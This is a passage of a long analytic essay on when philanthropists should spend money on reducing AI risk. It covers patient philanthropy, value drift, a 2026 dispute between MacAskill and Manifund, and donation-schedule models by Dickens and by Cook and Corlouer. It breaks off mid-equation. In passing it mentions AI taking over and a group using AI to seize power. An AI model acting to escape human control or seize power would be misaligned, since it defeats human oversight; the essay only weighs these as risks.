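Other people's impatience is a further reason to save. In *Give Later*, the economist Vivalt uses *r* = δ + μ*g*, the equation behind the British discount rate without its allowance for catastrophe. Most people would rather consume sooner, so they save only if the return *r* exceeds μ*g*, the part justified by economic growth. The difference is δ, and a donor who does not share that impatience earns it without minding the wait. If the return is 5%, of which 2% is due to growth, and the risk of catastrophe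 is 0.2% a year, the patient donor gains about 2.8% a year. Over thirty years, that more than doubles the value of the gift. The economist Philip Trammell bases a general case for "patient philanthropy" on the same observation.

Vivalt assumes a return of about 7% and growth of 3% to 4%, so the gap between them is slightly larger in her case. But part of the return on shares compensates investors for the risk of losing money, and a donor bears that risk too. Growth also affects existential risk work differently from gifts to the poor. Reducing risk by a basis point is no less valuable when people are richer, but researchers' wages rise with everyone else's, so a later dollar buys less of their time.

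MacAskill thought in 2019 that investment growth might be the least important consideration, because what donors learn while waiting can matter far more. Saving a life by distributing malaria nets cost about $3,500, while the US government spent about $7 million for each additional life it saved at home. A donor who discovered that difference while waiting could save about 2,000 times as many lives with the same money.

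Waiting can be better than spending now even when opportunities are getting worse. In MacAskill's "watch then pounce" example, the best project today is worth 1 per dollar. Each year there is a 10% chance that a project worth 2 appears, and otherwise the best available project loses a fifth of its value. Over seven years, the better project has a 52% chance of appearing, so waiting for it has an expected value of 1.04 per dollar even if the money earns nothing. The example leaves out the chance that the money becomes useless while the donor waits. If that chance is above about 9% a year, waiting has a lower expected value than spending now, however long the donor is prepared to wait.

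### What can go wrong while the money waits

An ordinary annual risk of catastrophe hardly changes the result. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction. Even at Ord's 0.18% a year, humanity has a 95% chance of surviving thirty years. The possibility that a danger will pass matters more, because money saved to reduce the risk from AI becomes useless for that purpose once AI is safely under control, just as it does if humanity goes extinct.

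Value drift is a change in the aims of a donor or the people who manage a fund. MacAskill would trust a later self who had changed their mind through careful thought and discussion, but not one who had grown rich and decided that the rich owe little to others. If the chance of harmful drift is 2% a year, the money has a 55% chance of still serving its purpose after thirty years. With a 5% annual return, the test then gives about 2.4. If the chance of drift is 5% a year, the test gives 0.93, and saving does less good than spending now even if a later dollar does as much good as one today.

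A donor can guard against drift by giving up control. In the United States, a donor-advised fund holds money that can go only to registered charities, so the donor can't take it back. The donor can still switch causes, though, and the money can't be used for election campaigns. Vivalt describes a stricter fund that pays out the legal minimum each year and everything else in year ten, with no changes allowed. That could work for cash transfers to poor households, but it suits existential risk badly, because nobody knows today which project will be the best use of the money in ten years, and the fund's managers couldn't act on what they learn in the meantime.

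Governments may also take the money. In the 1530s Henry VIII confiscated the property of the English monasteries, some of which had held it for centuries. A modern government could tax foundations heavily or nationalise the AI companies they had invested in. If a small group used AI to seize power, legal ownership might offer no protection. These events are most likely in the scenarios where AI investments would have grown fastest.

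Opportunities also disappear over time. MacAskill guessed in 2019 that the best ones were getting worse on balance, because earlier donors had taken the easiest. Eradicating smallpox cost $1.6 billion in today's money and saved at least 60 million lives, or about $27 per life, and efforts against polio and measles have proved harder and more expensive. Vivalt doubts that the present is the best moment in all of history to do good. This doubt is a reasonable starting assumption, but anyone who accepts the time of perils hypothesis has a specific reason to think this century is unusual.

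In a 2019 chapter, MacAskill suggests scoring six considerations, including opportunities, knowledge and values, from 1 to 7 and adding the scores, but he warns readers not to rely on the total. Adding is particularly misleading when the money may arrive too late, because a good score for growth can hide a near-zero chance of using the money, a problem that multiplying avoids.

### The dispute of 2026

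In July 2026, MacAskill and Tom Davidson made a much more specific case for saving in the Forethought podcast *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do most AI research and progress speeds up sharply. They described their ideas as early research. They think a donor who takes this possibility seriously should expect to earn perhaps 10 to 100 times the original investment, because share prices do not yet reflect the possibility. They would spend most of the money during the explosion rather than before it.

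If the money grows tenfold, *E* × *S* has to exceed only 10%, and if it grows a hundredfold, only 1%. MacAskill and Davidson also expect some later dollars to do more good than today's, because donors could buy AI labour instead of competing for scarce staff. These AIs could research defences against pathogens, computer security, and neglected theoretical subjects such as population ethics. Large institutions would be slow to react to the new prices, leaving bargains for donors who adapted faster.

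Those returns require the market to be badly wrong. One reader of the published reply to MacAskill remarked that if such profits were easy, everyone able to make them should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Some of the growth has already happened. Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, reached a value of $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares in late 2026. A further tenfold rise would take it to $15 trillion, and a hundredfold rise to $150 trillion, more than the world's yearly output. A donor hoping for a hundredfold return needs a smaller company or a riskier investment.

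Manifund, a platform that helps donors fund charitable projects, replied with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, which Carol N (2026) posted on the EA Forum in August. According to the post, a draft by MacAskill estimates that a large donor might give 5% of its present budget before the end of 2029. The post argues for giving 30% to 50% in that time.

Manifund's first reason for giving now is that charitable funding will grow faster than any one donor's investments. Most future donors who expect rapid progress in AI already own shares in AI companies. In the post's example, $1 billion given this year would be half of all the funding. If the donor instead invests it until it grows to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors are waiting to give will have grown to $1 trillion, and the donor will provide only 1% of the total.

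It also argues that new organisations need time to find out what works and to earn trust, and that donors need practice before they can give very large sums well. MacAskill accepts part of this. He says the best use of money now is often to prepare for faster and better giving later, and that good opportunities might already absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund thinks ordinary grants already provide much of that preparation, since they help start organisations and show donors which projects succeed.

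Manifund gives the US elections, on which people would spend $20 billion in 2026, as an example of an opportunity that could absorb far more money. That spending shows elections can absorb the money, but not that the money would do much. If returns are logarithmic, adding $100 million to $20 billion would make little difference, though a donor might do better in a few neglected contests.

The objection about control is stronger. MacAskill suggests that donors could eventually let an aligned AI system run a foundation. To Manifund, waiting for better AI and then paying it to solve alignment sounds like "we're just letting AI take over". A donor whose main aim is to make AI trustworthy can't rely on having trustworthy AI to spend the money. The plan makes more sense for problems that would remain after AI had been made trustworthy.

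MacAskill also has doubts. He and Davidson discuss the risks that new money will crowd out a patient donor's, that heavy spending will attract dishonest applicants, and that a richer world will offer worse opportunities. He worries most that learning to give on a large scale may take a sequence of real-world lessons that no amount of AI labour can shorten. If a foundation needs five rounds of grants to learn how to spend $10 billion well, and each round takes a year to show results, it can't wait until the explosion begins to start making grants.

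They also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. Saving lets a donor with $10 billion avoid the worse projects they would soon have to accept if they spent now, but someone with $10,000 can give it all to the best project available today.

### When everyone's money grows

The result changes if other donors' money grows as well. Suppose other funders will spend $10 billion on this year's problems, and the foundation could add $100 million, or 1%. If each doubling of resources adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, the foundation's gift adds about 0.14 points. Now suppose everyone invests and all the money grows tenfold. The foundation then adds $1 billion to $100 billion, which is still 1%, so on equally important problems its gift adds the same 0.14 points despite the growth. If there is also a 10% chance that the money arrives too late, the expected gain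 from waiting falls to about 0.13 points.

In the test, *G* is 10 and *E* is one tenth, so they cancel and the result is *S*. Since *S* is always less than 1, spending now is better than waiting. MacAskill's 2019 chapter gives the principle behind this, which is that a coming increase in money from donors with similar values is a reason to give sooner.

The next table shows the lowest value of *S* at which waiting breaks even for a small funder whose own money grows tenfold, under three of the returns curves discussed earlier.

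| Growth in total funding | Logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Open Philanthropy's curve for GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 30% | 17% | 15% |
| 10 times | 100% | 32% | 24% |
| 50 times | Cannot break even | 71% | 43% |
| 500 times | Cannot break even | Cannot break even | Cannot break even |

Manifund's example belongs in the last row, since total funding rises from $2 billion to $1 trillion. Investment growth accounts for a factor of ten, and donors who can't yet sell their shares account for the remaining factor of fifty. The factor of fifty looks high. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report, cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that wealth from leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving across all causes. But with logarithmic returns, Manifund's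 conclusion holds even with a much smaller increase, because any new money on top of the shared investment growth makes waiting worse.

Cheap AI labour isn't a reason to wait if every funder can buy it. If a dollar buys 100 times as much research for everyone, the foundation still provides 1% of the total. It gains from waiting only if it uses the new labour sooner or better than other funders do, which is why MacAskill and Davidson's argument about slow institutions matters so much.

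All of this assumes that each period has its own problems. If early and late money go towards one problem with a distant deadline, the calculation favours waiting. In Manifund's example, about $1 trillion will be spent on that problem whatever the foundation does. Giving $1 billion now raises the total by about 0.1%, while $10 billion later raises it by 1%, so waiting is ten times better before allowing for the risk of delay. Cheaper AI labour would increase the advantage of waiting, because today's research would be a tiny part of all the research done before the deadline.

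So the foundation has to identify which projects have a deadline before the new money arrives. These include work on an election and training people who will advise governments during rapid AI progress. In a comment on Carol N's post, Denkenberger adds trials of crops under simulated nuclear winter and pilot factories for resilient foods. These take years, and he expects the risks of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher when AGI is close. Work on a theory of how to combine the preferences of billions of people can probably wait.

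Donors also disagree about what will be left to do after AI becomes very powerful. In another comment, Denkenberger quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks that by then people will be dead, or will have lost control, or will be succeeding with plenty of money. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), the investor and writer Dickens similarly assumes that his money will stop mattering. Carol N suggests that MacAskill disagrees because he puts improving the future ahead of preventing extinction. MacAskill returned to that aim in October with Mia Taylor in Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026). It discusses buying AI labour during the explosion and why wealthy donors should consider letting others direct much of their giving.

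If returns are logarithmic in each period, investment growth does not change how a whole field should divide its budget, because tenfold growth adds the same amount to the later chance of success whether the field saves half its money or nine tenths of it. Spending 5% before the end of 2029 is then right only if the later period matters 19 times as much as the earlier one, after allowing for the chance that the money comes too late. Spending 30% to 50% implies that it matters between one and 2.3 times as much. The weights for the years before 2029 in tlevin's newsletter post are 44% with an adjustment for leverage and 15% without it, both well above 5%.

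A single foundation should also consider how much the rest of the field is already saving. KSL reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Giving 5% of that by the end of 2029 would provide $5.6 billion for all the causes they support. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes an interview in which MacAskill expected the new money to "come online in a staggered way over the next year". A foundation with $1 billion in cash can act before then. Because others are already saving so much, it could spend all of its own money early without leaving the field short of savings.

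That reasoning is weaker if the promised money doesn't come. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have given away most of their fortunes. Coefficient Giving has said it wants to spend faster, but other donors may take years to build an organisation that can spend quickly. A modest reserve would let the foundation keep good projects running if their expected funding didn't arrive.

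### Holding or selling shares in AI companies

A donor who owns shares in an AI company can decide separately when to give and what to own until then. Someone who wants to save can sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere.

The main reason to sell AI shares is that many other donors own them too, and a dollar does more good when other donors have less. Suppose other funders have $10 billion, all in AI shares that are equally likely to triple or to fall to a fifth of their value, and a foundation has $100 million. If the foundation also holds AI shares, it will have 1% as much as the others in either case. If it holds cash, it will have 0.33% as much after a boom and 5% after a crash, an average of about 2.7%. If returns to spending are logarithmic, holding cash does more than twice as much good on average, even though AI shares have an expected return of 60% and cash has none.

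The argument for keeping the shares is called mission hedging, which means owning assets that rise in value when the problem gets worse. AI shares will probably do best if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work may be most urgent. In the example, keeping the shares is better only if the same success matters more than six times as much after a boom as after a crash. That is possible, but a boom may also leave the least time to spend the profits.

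Mowshowitz objects that investing in AI also speeds up the danger. Buying a listed company's shares from another investor gives the company no new money, so the effect is probably small. The effect is larger for a donor who joins a private funding round. A donor who works at the company or helps to govern it has other ways to influence it, and can usually still use them after selling some shares.

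Ownership can also distort grants. A foundation whose wealth depends on one AI company may hesitate to support a critic of that company or a law that would slow its products, and outsiders may distrust the groups it funds. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. But if the nonprofit keeps the shares, its future grants will still depend on their price.

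Employees who can't yet sell their shares could borrow against them and donate the money now, if the lender and the company allow it. A loan at 8% for one year is worthwhile if a dollar today does more than 1.08 times as much good as a dollar next year, which is plausible if billions of dollars are about to arrive. But employees would still owe the money if the share price collapsed, so they should borrow no more than they could repay in that case.

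## Calculating a spending schedule when the date of the danger is unknown

A foundation that decides to spend some money early and save the rest still needs a spending schedule, a plan for how much of the fund to spend each year. If it knew when the danger would arrive, it could plan to finish its useful spending by then. If it doesn't know the date, it may spend too slowly and have money left unused when the danger comes, or spend too fast and have nothing left for later years.

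### A rule for dividing the fund

Dickens had put much of his income from a technology company into a donor-advised fund and wanted to know how much to give each year. He assumed the money would stop mattering once AI had transformed the world. Early gifts have longer to build on one another, while later gifts are better informed. He did not know which advantage was larger, so he chose to give the same amount every year until the transformation. This means giving 20% of the fund a year if the transformation is five years away and 10% if it is ten.

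If the two dates are equally likely, he splits the fund in half and plans each half for one date. One half provides 10% of the whole fund a year for five years, and the other provides 5% a year for ten. So he spends 15% a year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five. A foundation with $1 billion would spend $150 million a year, then $50 million a year. If AI arrived after five years, the foundation would still have $250 million.

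With many possible dates, the share of the starting fund to give in year *T* is

the sum of *p*(*t*)/*t* over all dates *t* from *T* onwards,

where *p*(*t*) is the chance that the date is *t* years away. Uncertainty raises the first year's spending. The average date in the example is 7.5 years away, and a donor who knew that was the true date would give only 13.3% a year. The chance of an early date raises the rate by more than the chance of a late one lowers it.

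Dickens's own median estimate was seven years. If the date were known to be seven years away, a donor would give about 14% of the starting fund each year. Given his uncertainty, the rule is to give around 20% of the starting fund in the first year and less later. He tried two probability curves. In the first, the date is as likely to be twice the median as half of it. The second rules out the first three years and makes very long delays more likely. The second curve leads to more early spending, but the two schedules are similar.

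He advises donors to recalculate before each gift, because they will have learned something since the last one. But repeating the calculation changes the schedule even if they have learned nothing. In the example with two dates, recalculating every year produces gifts of 15%, 15.3%, 16%, 17.3% and 21.3% of the starting fund, which leaves only 3% a year for the last five years. Each time, the donor takes money saved for the later date and splits it between both dates again. It is better to keep track of the two halves and move money between them only when the odds change.

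The rule also treats a dollar as equally useful whichever date turns out to be right, whereas Forethought recommends weighting each date by leverage as well as probability. If work does three times as much good when AI arrives in five years, the donor should assign 75% of the fund to that date. The donor would then spend 17.5% of the fund a year for the first five years and 2.5% a year after that.

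Dickens left out investment returns because he expects about 5% a year after inflation, which would hardly change the result. One reader thought 50% to 100% a year was reasonable for funds that specialise in AI. Dickens replied that other investors can also see those funds' past success, and that shares that do very well for three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards.

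### From money to a chance of success

Dickens's rule assumes that equal yearly gifts are best if the date is known. Testing that assumption requires a model of what the money achieves. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximize the chance that AGI turns out well. The funder can buy research, which includes technical knowledge and trained researchers, or influence over how others develop AGI, which can come from anything from personal contacts to legislation.

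The equations below use their main estimates, which users can change. A prime means the yearly rate of change. Money, *M*, grows at the rate *r* and falls with spending on research, *a*, and on influence, *b*:

*M*′ = *rM* − *a* − *b*.

They set *r* at 20% a year in 2022, falling towards 8.5%. Spending adds to the stock of research, *R*, with diminishing returns, and about 3% of the stock becomes outdated each year:

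*R*′ = *a*^0.3 − 0.03*R*.

With money measured in millions of dollars, spending $100 million a year produces about 4 units of research a year, and $200 million produces 4.9. The stock of influence, *I*, has even steeper diminishing returns and loses half its value in less than three years, as people change jobs and new AI companies overtake old ones:

*I*′ = *c* × *b*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*.

The term *I*^0.3 means that people who already have influence can easily gain more. The factor *c* allows for competition from others who want to influence AI developers. It starts at 1 in 2015, falls to 0.6 by 2022 and eventually reaches 0.02, when influence costs 50 times as much as in 2015.

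Research and influence combine into preparedness, *S*:

*S* = (0.6*R*^0.3 + 0.4*I*^0.3)^(1/0.3).

If both stocks are 100, preparedness is 100. Doubling research alone raises it to 154, but losing all influence lowers it to 18, because a safety technique does little good if no AI developer uses it. The chance of success if AGI arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness at that moment:

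*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))).

*S*₀ is the preparedness needed for a 50% chance of success, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. Cook and Corlouer defined three levels of difficulty by the chance of success if AGI arrived immediately: 25% (easy), 10% (medium) and 4% (hard). The curve is also flatter for harder problems. To reach a 50% chance, the funder would need about 5.5 more units of preparedness in the easy case, 22 in the medium case and 64 in the hard case.

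Finally, the model adds up success over every possible arrival date:

*U* = ∫ *Q*(*t*) × *p*(*t*) × e^(−0.02*t*) d*t*.

Here *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time *t*. The last factor discounts by 2% a year for the chance that another catastrophe, or something unforeseen, makes the work useless before AGI arrives. This rate is high if it covers only existential risk, since Ord's estimates for all existential risks except AI add up to less than 0.1% a year. *U* is the discounted chance of success, and the funder chooses *a* and *b* in every year to maximize it.

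### How to find the best schedule

Choosing how much to spend at each moment is a problem in optimal control, the mathematics of steering something that changes over time, such as a rocket with limited fuel. Money, research and influence each have a "shadow price", which is how much one more unit at that moment would raise the final result. On the best schedule, the last dollar spent on research, the last dollar spent on influence and a dollar saved all add the same amount to the final result, because otherwise the funder could do better by moving money to whichever adds more.

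Since a saved dollar grows, the good done by the last dollar spent each year must fall at the rate of investment growth. If money grows by 20% a year, the last dollar spent next year must do 83% as much good as the last dollar spent this year. Because leftover money has no value in the model, the schedule must also use up all the money by the end of the period, which Cook and Corlouer set at 2100.

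In a simplified version of the problem, AGI is equally likely to arrive at the end of either of two stages, and savings double between them. Each stage produces research equal to its spending raised to the power of 0.3, and every unit of research adds the same amount to the chance of success. Research from the first stage helps whenever AGI arrives, while research from the second helps only if it arrives at the later date, so it counts half as much. The best plan is to spend two thirds of the initial savings in the first stage.

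If savings did not grow at all, the best share for the first stage would be 73%, only slightly more than two thirds. Growth matters little because doubling the money in the second stage produces only 23% more research. The chance of the early date matters more. If it falls from 50% to 10%, the best share falls from two thirds to 46%.

Cook and Corlouer's full equations have no neat solution, so they used a computer to search for the best schedule. They warn that the search sometimes stops at a schedule that is better than any similar one but not the best overall.

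### High spending rates and modest gains

The table shows the best average rate of spending from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the money the funder has at the time. The figures in brackets show how much higher the discounted chance of success is than it would be if the funder always spent 4% a year.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38% higher) | 30% (39% higher) | 35% (12% higher) |
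| 2040 | 18% (18% higher) | 12% (15% higher) | 6–8% (6% higher) |
| 2050 | 15% (12% higher) | 10% (12% higher) | 5–9% (2% higher) |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3% of their available money a year. Open Philanthropy, for example, spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. If a sixth of its capital was for AI, it spent less than 3% of that share.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely by 2030 but slower spending if it is likely to take longer. This is probably because a funder facing a harder problem starts on the flat part of the S-shaped curve, far from where extra preparedness makes much difference. With decades available, the funder does better to let the money grow until it can afford to reach the steep part, but a few years is too short for that. Cook and Corlouer found the same pattern when they changed the size of the fund. A funder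 with a tenth of the money saves for longer, while one with ten times as much immediately spends at a much higher rate.

A higher discount rate also brings spending forward. Slower investment growth lowers the best spending rate, but that rate stays above both the growth rate and what funders were spending. If influence is essential and about to become very expensive, the funder should spend quickly even when AGI probably won't arrive until 2050. Conversely, even with a median arrival date of 2030, it may be best to save for the chance that AGI comes late if success is very unlikely without much more preparation, the discount rate is low and research can largely replace influence.

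Better timing helps less than the differences in spending rates might suggest. A funder who spends only the fund's returns, keeping the fund the same size, usually does about 5% to 15% worse than with the best schedule. With Cook and Corlouer's main inputs, the discounted chance of success is about 32%, so a 15% gain would be about 4 percentage points. By their figures, having about a third more money could help the funder as much.

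Even a gain of 4 points is large, but the model assumes that money is very effective. With almost no money, the chance of success is 3%, so a fund of $4 billion adds about 29 points. That is $1.4 million per basis point, about a quarter of the price that NunoSempere considered a bargain. Cook and Corlouer point out that their curve describes only worlds where safety work can change the outcome, and that adding other worlds would not change the best schedule. It would, however, reduce the gain from better timing. Suppose that, whatever funders do, there is a 25% chance that AGI turns out well and a 25% chance that it turns out badly. Better timing then adds only 2 points, and the relative gain falls from 15% to 5%.

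A second version of the model concerns capacity, which includes people, skills and trust as well as money. The funder can let capacity grow or use it up on direct work that soon loses its value. Because capacity is assumed to grow by 40% a year at first, the best plan initially uses up to about 3% of it a year if the median date is 2040 or 2050, and 5% to 10% if it is 2030. The plan uses capacity most heavily after the most likely arrival date of AGI. If AGI came on that date, the funder would have held back most of its effort, which is a strong reason to doubt the assumed growth.

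### Money left over after AGI

An earlier model gave much lower spending rates. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, assumed that AGI kills everyone unless researchers have done enough safety work, and that nobody knows how much is enough. Donors decide once per decade how much to spend, and they invest the rest. If humanity survives, they can spend the leftover money on other good things, and its value is the logarithm of the amount.

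With a median date of 2050, the best spending rate in this model peaks at about 3% a year. If the median date is a century away, donors should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year. Even if it is only ten years away, they should spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1% to 2% a year after that.

| Model | AGI about 7–10 years away | AGI about 30 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Dickens, 2021 | 5% a year | 3% a year at its peak |
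| Cook and Corlouer | 25–35% a year | 5–15% a year |
| Dickens, 2026 | About 20% of the starting fund | About 5% of the starting fund |

(The last figure assumes that the possible dates stretch in proportion to the median.)

The rates are low mainly because leftover money has value in the model. Suppose donors have $100 million and a 50% chance of survival. If the model counts money in millions of dollars, spending another tenth of the fund is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of survival by at least 1.2 percentage points. Cook and Corlouer's model gives leftover money no value, so any increase would be enough if the money had no better use before AGI. An early draft of Dickens's model also gave leftover money no value, and it produced far higher spending, in some cases the entire remaining budget in one decade.

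A reader, William Kiely, objected that the value of a future with friendly AGI would hardly depend on how much money donors had left. He thought donors should simply maximise the chance of reaching that future. Dickens replied that he had no settled view of the world after AGI. He had added leftover money to the model because, if donors could buy only safety research, the best schedule would obviously be to buy a lot of it.

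Kiely's version suits a foundation that cares only about surviving AGI. Other foundations may have good uses for money afterwards, and MacAskill and Davidson argued in their Forethought podcast that donors should not treat AGI as a hard deadline for spending. But a logarithm is a poor way to represent the value of money left after AGI, because the answer then depends on the unit of money. With the same fund measured in single dollars, the extra spending has to raise the chance of survival by only 0.3 percentage points, because the logarithm of the fund is larger and so extinction counts as a greater loss.

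### Testing Cook and Corlouer's assumptions

The model has about 40 inputs. Cook, who chose the estimates, wrote that he had thought about each for "at least five minutes", and only that long for some. His 90% range for the starting money is $1 billion to $15 billion, and his range for its current growth is 5% to 40% a year.

He later ran the model with ranges instead of single values for nearly all the inputs, to find simple schedules that work well on average. The best fixed rate was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He used few samples, so these results are rough, but they are a better guide for an uncertain funder than any one cell of the table. All these rates still exceed the 3% that funders were spending.

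The estimate of the starting money soon proved too high. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and time, and assumed that at least $4 billion was for AI risk. But $17 billion of the total was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, weeks after they published the model. Without his fortune, the money for AI risk would have been about $2 billion. When they tested the model with half the starting money, the discounted chance of success fell from 32% to 22%.

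The loss also undermines the 20% growth rate, which came from comparing the $32.3 billion with $10 billion in 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's money, the total had grown by only 6% or 7% a year. Cook and Corlouer had also tested 5% growth and found that the best spending rate was lower, but still higher than actual spending. Their conclusion that funders should spend faster may therefore still be right, even though their exact percentages no longer hold.

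Trammell, who argues for patient philanthropy, thought the model was broadly on the right track for someone who controls the whole AI safety budget. A funder who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond, which makes the problem a game that quickly becomes too complicated to solve. Cook replied that treating the field as one funder was reasonable because its donors share a goal.

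Funders who share a goal may still want to spend at different times. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), even one safety research organisation had five principal funders. Suppose a small foundation expects AGI soon and pays for a project that a more patient funder would otherwise have supported this year. The patient funder then spends its money later, so total spending this year does not rise. To bring spending forward, the small foundation has to find work that the patient funder would not have paid for this year.

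Cook and Corlouer considered the omission of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially if AGI is decades away. Universities and companies also study AI safety, but the model's stock of research grows only when the funder pays for it. They argued that this makes little difference if outsiders do very little, or if they do so much that the funder's schedule hardly matters. A funder has most reason to worry about the cases in between, where outside work could bring the steep part of the curve within reach sooner or make some of the funder's own research redundant.

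The model also fixes the probabilities of the arrival dates, so it doesn't count the extra time gained by a campaign that delays AGI. Cook and Corlouer doubted that funders could delay an early arrival by much. If funders could, the best schedule would put more money into influence.

In the model, returns to spending stay the same from year to year, and there is always another project to fund, even if it is slightly worse. In practice, a funder that suddenly spends ten times as much may run out of good projects. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* names staff time as the main limit on the funder's growth. But like Manifund, it also points out that organisations need time to grow, a reason to spend early that the model leaves out.

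### Spending after a warning

A funder might get a warning shortly before AGI arrives, which Cook and Corlouer call a "fire alarm". They assume no warning in their main results, but they also tested one that comes six months ahead and allows the funder to spend 10% of its remaining money. This raised the discounted chance of success by 36%. A year's warning that allowed the funder to spend 20% raised it by 56%.

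In this test, the prospect of a warning raised early spending, though one might expect it to favour saving. This may be because spending after the warning works like a larger starting fund, which brings the steep part of the curve within reach. But Cook also wrote that without a warning, spending would probably have been faster in his later results, which is the opposite effect. It is therefore unclear from the model whether a funder who expects a warning should save more.

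Trammell found a mistake in this part of the model that makes the value of spending after the warning depend on the unit of money. Cook and Corlouer expected money to buy little research at the last minute, so they lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05. Suppose the funder spends at a rate of $800 million a year. Counted in millions, 800^0.05 is about a fifth of 800^0.3, so the same spending produces a fifth as much research after the warning as before it. Counted in billions, 0.8^0.05 is 6% larger than 0.8^0.3, and the warning makes research slightly more productive. (Both comparisons leave out the effect of existing research.)

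Trammell thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numbers unreliable. Cook answered that the choice of unit did not affect the main results, because they included no spending after a warning, and that counting in millions kept the effect in the intended direction. He planned to use the same exponent before and after the warning and multiply the later returns by a constant, which would fix the problem. But the gains of 36% and 56% depend on the unit, so a funder should not rely on them.

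Cook and Corlouer also assume that the funder spends at a steady rate between the warning and AGI. This makes sense in their model, where all the danger comes at the end. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company whose AI takes 18 months to progress from automating computer programming to outperforming the top human experts. Danger builds up throughout that time. Safety knowledge reduces the danger in every month after it is gained, so it helps much more if gained in the first month than in the seventeenth, when little of the period remains. In most of Gan's cases, the company should therefore give safety research more computing power early on, relative to what it gives its customers.

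A foundation that expects this kind of gradual danger should prepare to release money as soon as a warning comes. A fund of $1 billion would have to spend $100 million in six months to match the shorter warning in Cook and Corlouer's test, and it could hardly spend that money well unless it had already chosen organisations with the staff to use it. The foundation may also doubt that the warning is real, and some of its investments may take months to sell.

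### What a better forecast is worth

Since the best schedule depends so much on the date, a funder might pay for better forecasts. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to estimate the value of better forecasts. It compares a forecast with a median date of 2027 to one from the prediction website Metaculus with a median of 2039.

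Suppose a funder facing a problem of medium difficulty is almost certain of the later forecast, then becomes almost certain of the earlier one and changes its schedule. If the new belief is right, the discounted chance of success is 35% to 40% higher than it would have been on the old schedule. The opposite change raises it by about 20%. Across all the cases Cook compared, the funders who could gain most from changing their schedule were those who faced a hard problem and were wrongly confident that AGI would come soon, because they had been spending money they would need later.

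Cook found little or no gain from adjusting the schedule when the funder's confidence in one forecast changed by less than 10 percentage points. Even a change from 40% to 60% made almost no difference, because the best schedule for an uncertain funder is already a compromise between the two forecasts.

A funder also can't know beforehand that new research will change its mind. If it is 95% confident in the later forecast, it should expect even perfect research to prove that forecast wrong only one time in 20. A one-in-20 chance of a 40% gain is worth about 2% on average. By Cook and Corlouer's figures, a $4 billion fund would gain roughly the same from another $170 million. Real research would be worth less, because no forecast could come close to certainty.

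In 2022, Cook thought funders were spending too little even if the later forecast was right, so they did not need a better forecast to know that they should spend more. By 2026 it was less obvious whether they should raise or lower their spending. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, then $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

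Whether that is fast enough depends on how much money the funder counts. A budget of $1 billion a year is 35% of a $2.9 billion fund but 5% of a $20 billion one. Cook and Corlouer assumed that 15% of the money they counted was for AI safety. If the same share of the $112 billion that Anthropic's co-founders have promised is for AI safety, that alone comes to nearly $17 billion. Spending $1 billion a year would be 6% of it, close to the best fixed rate in Cook's later results but far below the 25% to 35% in the table for AGI about eight years away.

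## How much a society should spend on safety, and when delay helps

Coefficient Giving's $1 billion a year is a large budget for a foundation, but only about 0.003% of US GDP. A whole society could spend far more, and it could also speed up or slow down the technologies that create the danger, which few foundations could do. Economists have tried to work out how much consumption a society should give up for safety, and whether faster growth makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

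### How growth can raise risk and then lower it

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a world where the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage with a risk of 0.2% a year, after which technology is almost perfectly safe. If the stage lasts 100 years, the cumulative risk is 18%. Doubling the growth rate shortens the stage to 50 years and lowers the risk to 9.5%. Stopping partway is the worst choice, because the yearly risk then never ends. Even at 0.1% a year, a society that stopped developing would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

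The argument works only if advanced technology eventually becomes safe. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed, though faster growth may bring it sooner. To explain why the danger might pass, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. Let *A* be the most that society could consume with its technology and *x* the share it actually consumes, so that consumption is *C* = *Ax*. The hazard rate is

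δ = *k* × *A*^α × *x*^β,

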